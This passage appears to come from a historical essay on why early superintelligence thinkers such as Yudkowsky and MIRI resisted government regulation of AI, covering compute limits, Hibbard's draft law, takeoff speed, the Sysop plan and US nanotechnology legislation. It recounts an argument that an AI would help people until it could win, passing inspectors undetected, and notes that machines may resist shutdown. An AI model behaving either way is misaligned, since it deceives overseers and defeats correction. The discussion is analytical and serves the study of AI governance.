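Hibbard's limit would be extremely strict today. He expected the chip technology of his day to stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second per chip. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the reduced precision common in AI training. If Congress had passed his law in 2003 and never amended it, it would now cover machines that fit under a desk.

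A limit on total operations can also become outdated by missing models it was meant to cover. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This fits the steady fall in the computation needed for a given ability, and it means developers can now make some very capable models without crossing the threshold in California's law.

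The disclosure alarmed some supporters of international limits on computing. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure included the later stages of training and called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" left open whether Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. In his view, the consequences depended on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need. He thought a threshold of 10²⁶ still separated the largest projects from the rest, but only by a small margin.

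Hibbard's type of limit would have covered all these models. Even a training run of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the legal threshold, would take more than 30 years on a machine at his limit, so any company that wanted a result sooner would have needed a licence. But it would also have required inspecting a vast amount of harmless computing.

Some developers have suggested measuring the model itself. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text. The companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit on loss stays just as strict when better methods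 make training cheaper. But loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

### The "human happiness" rule

Yudkowsky answered the draft law in less than two hours, attacking the value it required. He wrote that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness in faces, voices and body language would meet its goal equally well by drugging everyone into bliss or by making "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The program that recognised happiness would have learned from human examples, which would not have taught it to exclude microscopic smiling dolls.

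He added that inspectors would not notice the flaw. While the AI was too weak to replace people with dolls, the easiest way to produce smiles would be to help people, so the AI would appear to work. A clever AI would keep helping until it calculated that it could win, so Hibbard's embedded inspectors would have approved it.

Hibbard replied the next morning that an intelligent mind would develop a model of the world in which happiness meant family life, good health, freedom and a worthwhile occupation. A baby, he wrote, begins with simple responses to warmth and milk and grows to love its mother. He said he liked the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recorder.

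This reply does not meet the objection. With a better model of the world, an AI can better predict which actions will produce the signals it seeks, and making dolls may be one of them. The better model gives it no reason to want something else. Hibbard had made the same point four days earlier, when he wrote that values and intelligence are independent. His better argument was that Yudkowsky's objection would defeat any definition of values that a machine could measure, while developers could interpret the institute's vaguer guidelines as they liked. The two men were still arguing about this in June 2006, when Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem with this kind of learning.

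Yudkowsky thought the draft illustrated what was wrong with legislation. He wrote that "Congress is not capable of understanding how little it knows," and that this made it dangerous. In his view, democracy had known bugs, and Hibbard had just demonstrated one. He argued that people backed by a democratic mandate and indignant voters would lack the humility needed to survive the Singularity. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute. In a later note to his critique, Hibbard compared the institute's attitude toward the public to that of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s.

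Yudkowsky had found a serious fault, since the law's clause about happiness would have forced every large project to use the same dangerous design. But a government could have removed that clause and kept the limit on computing power, the chip controls and the inspections. Yudkowsky did not object to any of these in the passages of his reply that Hibbard preserved, and three weeks earlier he had agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous. A simple limit on size also avoids most of the assumptions he had rejected, because it does not require AI morality to be easy or officials to recognise a safe design.

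Yudkowsky said he was not inclined to pass regulations, but that if he were, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture, which he called "invariably fatal". Hibbard answered that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence. Yudkowsky was probably making a debating point, but he had described a law that he thought would prevent a disaster, many years before he called for a treaty.

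### Acting before a takeoff

A government can't react in time to a hard takeoff, but it can act beforehand. An earthquake lasts about a minute, so cities adopt building codes in advance. If a law takes three years to pass and enforce, and a takeoff lasts three weeks, work on the law must begin about three years before the takeoff. Speed is therefore a reason to start early, and a person who expects no second chance should want prevention more than a person who expects decades of warning.

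Yudkowsky wanted researchers to solve Friendliness before anyone built a seed AI, because nobody could correct a mistake during a hard takeoff, but he did not apply the same reasoning to law. Brian Atkins came closer in 2000, when he told Finney that any restrictions had "better happen soon", before the software was in widespread use. Atkins meant this as an objection, but he thought AI was at most 20 years away, which could still have given a legislature a long time to act.

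Concluding from a hard takeoff that policy does not matter requires another belief, most plausibly that governments respond only to visible danger. Hibbard believed something close to this, since he expected no serious political pressure until machines showed real intelligence. If he was right about politics and Yudkowsky was right about the speed of takeoff, no law would pass in time. That would be a reasonable ground for pessimism, but it is a judgement about politicians more than about AI. It also does not explain why nobody tried to persuade them, even though Joy had frightened many readers in 2000 by writing about machines that did not yet exist.

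One could also object that an early law would have been a bad one, because legislators in 2003 did not know what a dangerous AI would look like. This is a strong objection to the happiness rule but a weak one to the limit on computing power. Hibbard set that limit at 25 times the speed of the enormous facility he gave as an example, so a law containing only the limit would have restricted hardly anyone until computers improved. Hibbard had said that regulation at that stage would be counterproductive, but his own draft suggests that such a law could have avoided this problem.

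The expected speed of takeoff probably influenced Yudkowsky, who used it to decide which AIs were a matter for politics. It cannot have been his only reason, because his opinion of Congress and his doubts about written guidelines did not depend on takeoff being fast. Expecting slow change also did not reliably lead people to propose government action. Hibbard and Finney both expected it, but Hibbard drafted a law, while Finney only predicted that society might want one.

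### Progress since 2022

The public has been able to watch AI improve since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

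At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold a year. A law that took 18 months to pass and come into force would apply to models with horizons 32 times as long as those of the models that prompted it.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

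This history counts against the scenario in which AI goes from obscure to overwhelming before anyone notices. Large companies built the leading models, sold them to the public and competed to improve them, much as Finney and Hibbard had expected. Governments had several years to react, and some passed laws. These years fit fairly well with the gradual, competitive development that Yudkowsky rejected as an assumption in 2003.

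Slow progress toward human-level AI is much weaker evidence about what happens after that. A hard takeoff starts from roughly the human level, so AI could approach that level slowly and then suddenly jump beyond it. The important question is whether AI is now speeding up AI research, and whether each gain makes the next one come faster.

Some evidence comes from internal data that Anthropic let METR examine for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration,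 but it reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the pace changing in April 2024. That roughly coincided with human researchers changing their methods, as reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning grew. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

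A hard takeoff requires the speed of research to keep rising, as in the calculation where each doubling took half as long as the last. A single doubling, after which ten years of progress take five, is not enough. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) saw strong evidence in METR's findings that AI would soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. More capable AIs had supplied far more research labour than he expected. But researchers also need computers for their experiments, and a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some better methods may also emerge only in larger training runs, which extra researchers alone cannot provide.

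Secrecy may matter more in the next few years than it has since 2022. Companies use models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. 机器之心 pointed out that Anthropic's published data included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. METR could examine Anthropic's internal data only because the company agreed, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Hibbard's draft law would have put government inspectors inside the design team without requiring the company's permission.

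## Explanation: the plan to build it first

The people around the Singularity Institute expected a hard takeoff and meant to start it themselves, with an AI that would then protect everybody from other dangerous technologies. If they succeeded, governments would have nothing left to do about superintelligence, and until then governments could mainly hinder the work.

This belief explains active hostility better than the others do, because people who believe they are racing to save the world have good reason to fight a law that might slow their work, while people who only think a law is useless can ignore it.

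### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky (2000) announced his strategy to the extropians' list on 1 January 2000, in a message whose signature included the phrase "Voting for Libertarians". His strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), based its schedule on estimates of when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current rate and no Singularity intervened. The estimates were about 2010 for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading (copying a human mind into a computer).

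Yudkowsky wanted AI to prevent a nanotechnological war, so AI had to arrive about ten years early. He thought this was possible because investment could speed up AI research fairly easily. He ruled out uploading because it was thirty years behind nanotechnology and harder to accelerate. His target date for AI was 2010, though he preferred 2005.

He admitted that the dates were guesses, but they made any delay look dangerous. He also expected a successful AI to prevent the 150,000 deaths that occur worldwide every day. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a one-year delay, even if nobody ever used a nanotechnological weapon.

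Both losses from delay depend on the AI turning out well. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so a year of extra safety work that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would have saved 60 million lives on average, slightly more than the lives lost to the delay. Someone who thought the AI fairly likely to be safe would still want to hurry, while someone who saw a serious risk would want the extra year, unless nanotechnology was about to cause extinction first.

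### Politicians as interference

Yudkowsky listed the conditions for the easiest and safest path to the Singularity. They included rich supporters in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, company heads who did not object to using AI, and "no interference from politicians", which was the most he hoped for from them. He thought the whole list was probably unattainable, because the idea would spread beyond enthusiasts whatever he did.

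He did not expect a complete ban on AI research in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought hostile politicians were more likely to cut off public funding or require disclosure. Even so, he advised his supporters to prepare to oppose regulation of AI development, and to evade it if it passed. He wrote that if they could reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a matter of public policy, "I think maybe we should."

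This advice seems to conflict with the claim that laws on AI are futile, since there is no need to evade a law that has no effect. Yudkowsky evidently thought that a law could hurt his own project, whatever it did to others. Both beliefs can be true if a law restricts a visible American charity but not its foreign or hidden rivals, which was roughly his view of bans.

The strategy included some political work, but only at a late stage. Yudkowsky thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute could "meddle" in things like government hearings on biotechnology, and a sister organisation could lobby. One of his rules for changing the future was not to get sidetracked into problems of sociology or politics.

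He also distrusted political control inside the Institute. His nightmare, as he called it, was that the Institute's directors would lose their nerve or demand unworkable rules like Asimov's when the AI was almost ready to run. He argued that the deepest questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and that nobody should have the power to force an answer on the engineers, whether a board, a government or a vote of the whole planet. He wanted staff to be free to leave and take the code with them.

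The argument is consistent, but somebody still has to make the political choice of what the AI will value, and Yudkowsky's proposal gave that choice to the engineers. He asked himself who should decide how to program the final AI and answered, "Well, me, of course," then said more generally that it should be whoever knew the most about the AI.

### From an industry to a private team

Yudkowsky's original strategy was based on the premise that a private group could not build AI fast enough alone. He wanted to give away the basic design of an AI and a new programming language called Flare, and let volunteers improve them. Companies would adopt the software because it made programming cheaper, and their profits would pay for further improvements. The Institute would eventually turn the best version into a seed AI and, if necessary, spend a couple of million dollars to rent a supercomputer for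 a few days. Yudkowsky guessed that the work could begin with about $100,000.

After the Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note to the document saying that much of it was obsolete. The AI industry might be unnecessary, and the Institute no longer planned to develop its AI by open-source methods. Instead, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Yudkowsky explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. The earlier strategy remained as a fallback.

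The change left governments with even less to do. An AI industry would have had customers, products and employees, which bring a business under ordinary law, while a few researchers with computers would have attracted little attention. The change also meant that outsiders could no longer expect to read the code and find mistakes. But Yudkowsky gave a technical reason for it, so it is poor evidence that he was trying to hide from regulators.

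### The Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the finished AI would probably become a "Sysop" (system operator), which would underlie everything in the solar system as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. It would stop people from harming one another and otherwise leave them alone. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at another person's house, the attempt would fail.

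The alternative was a collection of independent communities, each with its own superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would be unstable if attack was easier than defence, because a single aggressor could destroy everyone without a superintelligence to protect them. He compared adding more superintelligences to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor is about 63% among 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and over 99% among 500. If defence was easier, he worried that nobody could rescue the inhabitants of a community whose rulers tortured them.

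This is close to a traditional argument for the state, that people are safe only under an authority strong enough to stop anyone from using force. Yudkowsky also gave the Sysop other work that governments do. It might offer each living person an equal share of the solar system and keep track of property from then on. To prevent poverty, it might also forbid people to create a new person without giving that person enough computing power to live on.

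Yudkowsky accepted an authority as powerful as the Sysop because he thought humans abuse power for evolutionary reasons that would not apply to an AI. A libertarian who distrusted every human ruler could therefore welcome it. However, he did not want programmers to impose the Sysop. The AI would choose this arrangement only if it predicted good results, and he listed several facts that might lead it to prefer many independent civilisations.

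*The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025) describes a talk that Yudkowsky gave to five people at a Foresight Institute conference in about 2001, where the audience objected that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. The account summarizes a pseudonymous writer's memories more than twenty years later, so its details are uncertain, but the objection is obvious.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A Sysop could enforce rules, but somebody had to choose them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people had more knowledge and quicker minds, were closer to their own ideals, and had spent longer maturing in one another's company.

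The AI would model people's minds, predict how their wishes would develop and look for agreement. In Yudkowsky's first version, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI would shut down safely. Otherwise, humanity's predicted wishes could produce a new "legislative procedure, god, or constitution". Yudkowsky guessed that people might choose a few background rules that would be easier to understand than any modern legal system.

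The proposal would replace a legislature with a prediction of what people would decide after much more thought. Yudkowsky intended it as a way to avoid taking over the world. He asked what advice he would give to al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence, and concluded that he should follow the same advice himself. By this reasoning, programmers should not write even a bill of rights into the AI, because that would impose their own opinions on everyone. They could keep an off switch, and might appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome.

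But the programmers would still choose how to extrapolate people's wishes and might choose the judge. Yudkowsky admitted that their choice of starting point could greatly affect humanity's future. A government or an international body could have reviewed that choice, but he was content to assign moral responsibility for the rescue to the Institute and its donors.

He also tried to keep people from arguing about what kind of world the AI would create. Members of SL4 had to donate to the Institute before they could debate it, at prices from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Anyone could point out a problem for free. This policy was closer to a rule against political discussion than his later essay "Politics is the Mind-Killer" was, but it covered life after superintelligence, and people could still discuss laws that might come before it.

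Neither the Sysop nor humanity's extrapolated wishes could protect anyone until the AI existed. Hibbard asked in 2006 how anybody would enforce safe design in the meantime, and the plan relied mainly on building the AI before anyone else did.

### Legg's objection

In September 2008 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, questioned whether the Institute could finish first. He was commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), in which Yudkowsky described realising that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI and had to stop. Legg understood Yudkowsky to want an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI before anyone at the Institute built a powerful machine. He called this strategy risky because he thought researchers without a concrete design would probably miss important problems, and he expected the first powerful AI to arrive before they had solved Friendliness.

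Suppose a powerful AI takes ten years to build and a full theory of safety takes fifteen. A project that completes the theory before it starts building will finish at least five years too late, however good its theory is.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness research was AI research with large classes of unstable designs ruled out, not work on a separate part that somebody could add to an AI. He thought people had to stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure to see what the problem required. Vladimir Nesov added that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

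Legg answered that this did not change his point. He argued that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It was therefore unlikely to be first or to affect humanity's future. Another reader responded that if Legg was right, "we're all doomed."

Nesov gave a good reason for a careful project not to hurry, but no reason to expect that project to win. If Legg was right about how long safety would take, careful researchers needed to slow their rivals down or persuade the leading project to use their work. The Institute had been trying to persuade other projects since 2001. A law might have slowed the rivals, so anyone who accepted both Nesov's and Legg's arguments had a stronger reason to want government action than Yudkowsky had seen in 2000.

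### How secret the plan was

*The Plan to Singularity* ends with something close to the AI takeover that Hibbard described in 2006. Yudkowsky imagined the Institute quietly renting its final computer. The AI would then develop nanotechnology, probably within days, and tiny machines would spread around the world until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The project would reveal what had happened only after that.

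*Creating Friendly AI* also recommends discretion. If an AI project unexpectedly entered a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call the Institute's specialist in Friendliness, and the specialist to tell no one else, including him. He made an exception for a future society so used to the idea of the Singularity that it could watch without panic.

Yet Yudkowsky put the plan on a public website, including the advice about regulation, and proposed that the Institute publish its accounts and salaries. He also published his theory of Friendly AI in full and urged other developers to use parts of it immediately, which a group that cared only about winning would have had little reason to do. For example, he suggested a safety counter for any program that could improve itself. If the program normally made 1,000 improvements a day, it should stop improving after 50,000 that its programmers had not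 checked, and shut down at 51,000.

Yudkowsky therefore wanted to be discreet about the final run and limit publicity beforehand, but he wrote openly about the theory and his intentions, so an interested official could have read about both.

MIRI, as the Institute was now called, reversed part of this arrangement in November 2018. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that it would keep most of its research results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them. He worried that understanding how to build safe AI better might also help people build more powerful AI, possibly years later and in ways nobody could predict. Researchers had also reported that they thought more freely in private. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the experiment because other researchers could learn from its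 consequences.

MIRI was mainly worried about what AI developers might do with its research. Soares expected the nondisclosure policy to make it harder to raise money, recruit staff and get useful criticism, and wrote that MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of these difficulties. MIRI's early openness may therefore have been partly due to its lack of money, as well as to Yudkowsky's principles.

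### Expecting to lose

If confidence in their own project kept these people from asking for government action, their interest in it should have grown when they stopped expecting to win the race. The early evidence does not fit this prediction well. In 2000 Yudkowsky already had a fallback in case nanotechnology came first, but none of his measures depended on a treaty or a law. He planned for survival stations in space and an AI designed in advance to run on nanotechnological computers, and he wanted the Institute to befriend private nanotechnology laboratories.

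His confidence in his own readiness also seems to have fallen before his argument with Hibbard. According to a reader of the 2008 essay, he realised in late 2002 that he had to stop. In May 2003 he still dismissed Hibbard's proposals, and the Institute still planned to build an AI.

By 2018 MIRI hoped to share its understanding with whoever built advanced AI, so it no longer needed to win the race itself. It still did not turn to government. Soares wrote that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone, and quoted Anna Salamon, a member of its board, who said it mostly left politics and outreach to others. Soares still thought it very possible that researchers would understand the problem in time. The explanation fits this better if what mattered was hope for a technical solution from any group, not only MIRI.

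MIRI's turn to policy in 2024 fits this broader version of the explanation. One reader of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the change on the grounds that safety research could not keep up. But by then ChatGPT had made AI a subject politicians wanted to discuss, which may also explain the change. It would be stronger evidence that hope for a technical solution had kept people from turning to government if someone had lost that hope before 2022 and turned to government at once.

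## Nanotechnology and the dissenters as test cases

Many of the people who discussed superintelligence in the 1990s also expected nanotechnology to be extremely dangerous, and several of them recommended arms control, public research programmes and official safety rules for it. A person's politics, contacts and income stay the same whichever technology they write about, so these alone cannot explain why someone wanted governments to deal with nanotechnology but not AI.

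The few members of the circle who were comfortable with government action provide a similar comparison, because if they left AI out of their proposals, dislike of the state was not the reason.

### Drexler and the Foresight Guidelines

Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised the idea of assemblers, molecular machines that could build objects, including copies of themselves, atom by atom. Drexler feared "grey goo", as Yudkowsky later did, but he also feared what states could deliberately do with the technology. He discussed AI in the book too, and warned that a government with both AI and self-copying machines might no longer need its people.

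Like Vinge and More after him, Drexler thought a ban would fail, but he also proposed a policy for governments. He wanted the democracies to keep the lead in developing nanotechnology, use it to build defences, and look for ways to cooperate with other powers.

The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson, drafted safety rules called the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a 1999 workshop. Under these rules, developers would not build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. They would limit the spread of any self-copying system, make it traceable, and share the means of making such systems only with responsible people who had accepted the rules. The institute also suggested that copying should require materials not found in nature and encrypted codes that expire.

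The rules were voluntary. Peterson told a US House committee in 2003 that they drew on the early days of biotechnology, when voluntary drafts had slowly become requirements, and she expected the same to happen again.

An inspector could check compliance with most of these rules by examining the machine, for example to see whether it needs an artificial material to copy itself. Yudkowsky accepted in 2001 that rules like these were fairly easy to verify, but argued that a rule about an AI's goals would not be.

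### The hearing of 9 April 2003

In early 2003 Congress was considering H.R. 766, a bill to fund and coordinate federal research on nanotechnology. Bill Joy's article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt people, had made some members uneasy. The House Science Committee then held a hearing, transcribed in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not share the fear that self-copying robots would turn the world into "gray goo", but he wanted a solid debate.

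Two of the four witnesses, Ray Kurzweil and Peterson, belonged to the circle that discussed superintelligence, and both later spoke at the first Singularity Summit. The other two were Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.

Kurzweil opposed giving up nanotechnology as a field. He said that hundreds of separate lines of research were leading to it, so stopping it would mean stopping nearly all technology, which only a totalitarian state could do. He also argued that development would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise. He recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers would give up particular dangerous technologies, such as machines able to copy themselves in the wild. He also wanted oversight by regulatory bodies, computer-assisted surveillance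 by the police and much more public money for defences.

Peterson's written statement, *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), came closer to a plan for governments. She cited Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the view that delays and bans were infeasible, and added that law-abiding nations that waited would hand the lead to others. She considered deliberate abuse the most serious danger, and to address it she proposed an open international research programme among the democracies, with a parallel project to verify arms control.

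Peterson's reason for hurrying was very close to Yudkowsky's argument that AI would keep getting easier to build. A project to develop advanced nanotechnology in 2003 would have to be large, and therefore visible and relatively easy to monitor. As tools improved around the world, others could do the work faster and in places that were hard to watch. Yudkowsky had concluded that a private group should build a safe AI soon. Peterson concluded that the safest course might be a fast, well-funded project "where it can be closely watched by all interested parties", which she estimated would take 10 to 15 years.

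Colvin and Winner had more immediate concerns. Colvin wanted 5% of the research budget spent on social, ethical and environmental questions, particularly whether tiny particles in products like sunscreen were toxic. She doubted that self-copying machines were possible in the form people proposed. Winner wanted Congress to choose panels of ordinary citizens, much as courts choose juries, to hear evidence and advise on policy. He also warned that professional ethicists tended to become too friendly with the scientists they studied and rarely said no.

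Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, objected that such panels would give a platform to "the very nuts" that scientists were trying to overcome. Kurzweil replied that he too worried about excessive bureaucracy and regulation, but that open debate was different and would help.

### Sherman's question

Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, then raised superintelligence. He told the witnesses that "intelligence is the most explosive thing in the universe" and compared the arrival of a more intelligent species to Neanderthals first meeting modern humans. He asked each witness how many years any branch of nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any known human's.

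Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029, and Colvin said 45. Peterson said 25 to 30, and said she was surprised to hear the question there. Winner answered, "Actually, I hope never", and asked why the public should pay to create a race of post-humans. He thought people would be profoundly distressed when they found out and that the matter needed wider debate.

A member of Congress had just invited two of the best-known people in the field to discuss superintelligence on the record, and both treated his question as one about timing. None of the witnesses went on to propose a law, agency or treaty for such machines. Kurzweil said the technology would enhance the human species rather than create a successor to it, and Peterson defended forecasts that sound like science fiction.

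This is only moderately good evidence about their views, because the committee had asked them to discuss nanotechnology and Sherman had left them only a few seconds each. But Peterson had come with a plan for nanotechnology arms control, and could have added in a sentence that superintelligence needed one too.

Another member, David Wu of Oregon, supplied a precedent in the nuclear test ban, which he observed was in effect a ban on experiments that many nations had accepted. He contrasted it with the church's treatment of Galileo and said it was Congress's job to decide where a new technology fell between those two cases.

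Sherman had been interested in the subject for at least three years. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2000) for 17 May 2000, a month after Joy's article appeared, he ranked "engineered intelligence" with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation. He used the term for minds that people might create through biology, computing or nanotechnology. He planned a bill for a national commission on the subject, and wanted work on the ethics, laws and international agreements to begin before the science arrived. Sherman said that Einstein had warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb only a few years before it existed, and that the ethics had never caught up.

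Sherman's staff had advised him not to mention the subject because "you will look weird", which is direct evidence that fear of ridicule discouraged officials. He gave the speech anyway, two months before Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute. So at least one legislator was willing to listen throughout the years when Yudkowsky and More argued that legislators could do no good.

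### Public Law 108-153

Within eight months of the hearing, superintelligence had entered federal law. When H.R. 766 was introduced in February 2003, it required research on "societal and ethical concerns" but didn't list any. Sherman then proposed an amendment on non-human intelligence, and the committee accepted it, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*. The House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) contains the amended text. The Senate made the wording more explicit, and President Bush signed the result on 3 December as the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Public Law 108-153.

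| Version | Machine intelligence among the listed concerns | Study of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, February 2003 | None | None |
| House committee, May 2003 | "the possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | Within six years, covering AI and "human brain extenders" |
| As signed, December 2003 | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" | By June 2005, covering AI and the enhancement of human intelligence |

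The committee's list of topics for the safety study closely follows Kurzweil's testimony. It includes self-copying machines, their release in natural environments, restrictions on who may develop the technology, encryption and defensive technologies. It also includes "brain extenders", an expression Kurzweil had used. He had taken several of these points from the Foresight Guidelines, so a small nonprofit's draft rules helped shape an Act of Congress.

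The Act required a research programme on the listed concerns, public discussions that might include citizens' panels, and a single National Research Council study of whether standards or guidelines were necessary. It did not regulate anything or guarantee a particular sum for this work. According to The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), Sherman and Chris Bell of Texas had asked the committee to reserve 5% of the research money for social and ethical questions, but the committee voted this down. The committee's version of the bill authorised about $2.4 billion over three years, so 5% would have been roughly $118 million. Most of that would probably have gone to subjects like toxic particles, but a tiny fraction would have paid for more work on superintelligence than the Singularity Institute could afford.

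The results were meagre. The advice on responsible development in *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review, was mainly about how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. The National Science Foundation began funding university centres on nanotechnology and society in 2005, and the centre at Arizona State University held citizens' panels on human enhancement in 2008. Those panels addressed the part of the clause about enhancing human intelligence, but the part about AI seems to have led to no rule or research programme of its own.

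This may be because the clause covered only AI developed with nanotechnology and gave the job to agencies whose expertise was in materials and chemistry. Officials could have read it to include ordinary computers, since Kurzweil had told the committee that the smallest features of electronic chips already met a common definition of nanotechnology. But they would have needed a reason to do so. People who expected superintelligence were best placed to give them one, and most of those people did not want officials involved.

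### Sherman's proposal for a pause

In *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he later revised, Sherman (2007) called the subject more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons. He exaggerated when he told his audience that the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, since Colvin had said 45 and Winner had declined to give a date.

Sherman distinguished intelligence from ambition, by which he meant an instinct to survive and a desire to change the world in order to do so. He gave the example of his washing machine, which did not seem to care whether he switched it off, and his pet mouse, which did. He thought a very intelligent computer might lack ambition, like the washing machine, and he had urged DARPA to design useful computers without self-awareness, or at least without ambition. With planning, he thought, people could have the benefits of supercomputers without creating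 new levels of intelligence, and could "then pause and decide" whether they wanted a new intelligent species at all.

The distinction is less secure than Sherman hoped. A machine will do worse at almost any goal if someone switches it off, so it may resist shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. Sherman also relied on gradual progress. He expected the benefits to arrive long before the dangers, leaving decades for reflection unless people wasted them. Hibbard likewise expected a soft takeoff and put his trust in a machine's motives.

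Sherman kept returning to the idea. Nearly two decades after the speech, his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed that Congress endorse joint research by the government and leading AI companies on controlling self-awareness, ambition and self-replication in AI systems.

### Hughes and a global regulator

James Hughes gave the circle's broadest defence of regulation in his 2007 essay *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*. He began with Joy's article and an environmental group's later call for a moratorium on nanotechnology. He compared these proposals with existing efforts to control nuclear and biological weapons, and argued for a global regulatory system that would make genetic, molecular and information technologies safe and spread their benefits fairly.

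By including information technology, Hughes applied one approach to both nanotechnology and AI. He did the same in person. In 2006 he called for moderate rules against runaway AI, and at the 2007 Summit he suggested licences for dangerous minds. However, his proposals were less specific than Hibbard's limit on computing speed, and his examples of successful control involved weapons that need unusual materials or organisms.

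More was just as consistent on the other side. He opposed relinquishing any of Joy's technologies and gave the same reasons for all of them. Yudkowsky also opposed bans on both nanotechnology and AI. Politics is a reasonable explanation for the views of men like Hughes and More, since a strong opinion about the state should produce similar answers for different technologies, but it does not explain well why some people's answers changed with the technology.

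### Bostrom on existential risk and the singleton

Nick Bostrom is a more revealing case because he accepted very strong government powers in principle, which a libertarian would be very unlikely to do. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he included badly programmed superintelligence in his list of risks. He argued that individual countries will provide too little protection from extinction because it benefits everyone, including people who do not pay for it. He called for an international framework for action and for readiness to use pre-emptive force as a last resort, and wrote that respect for national sovereignty was no excuse for failing to counter a major existential risk.

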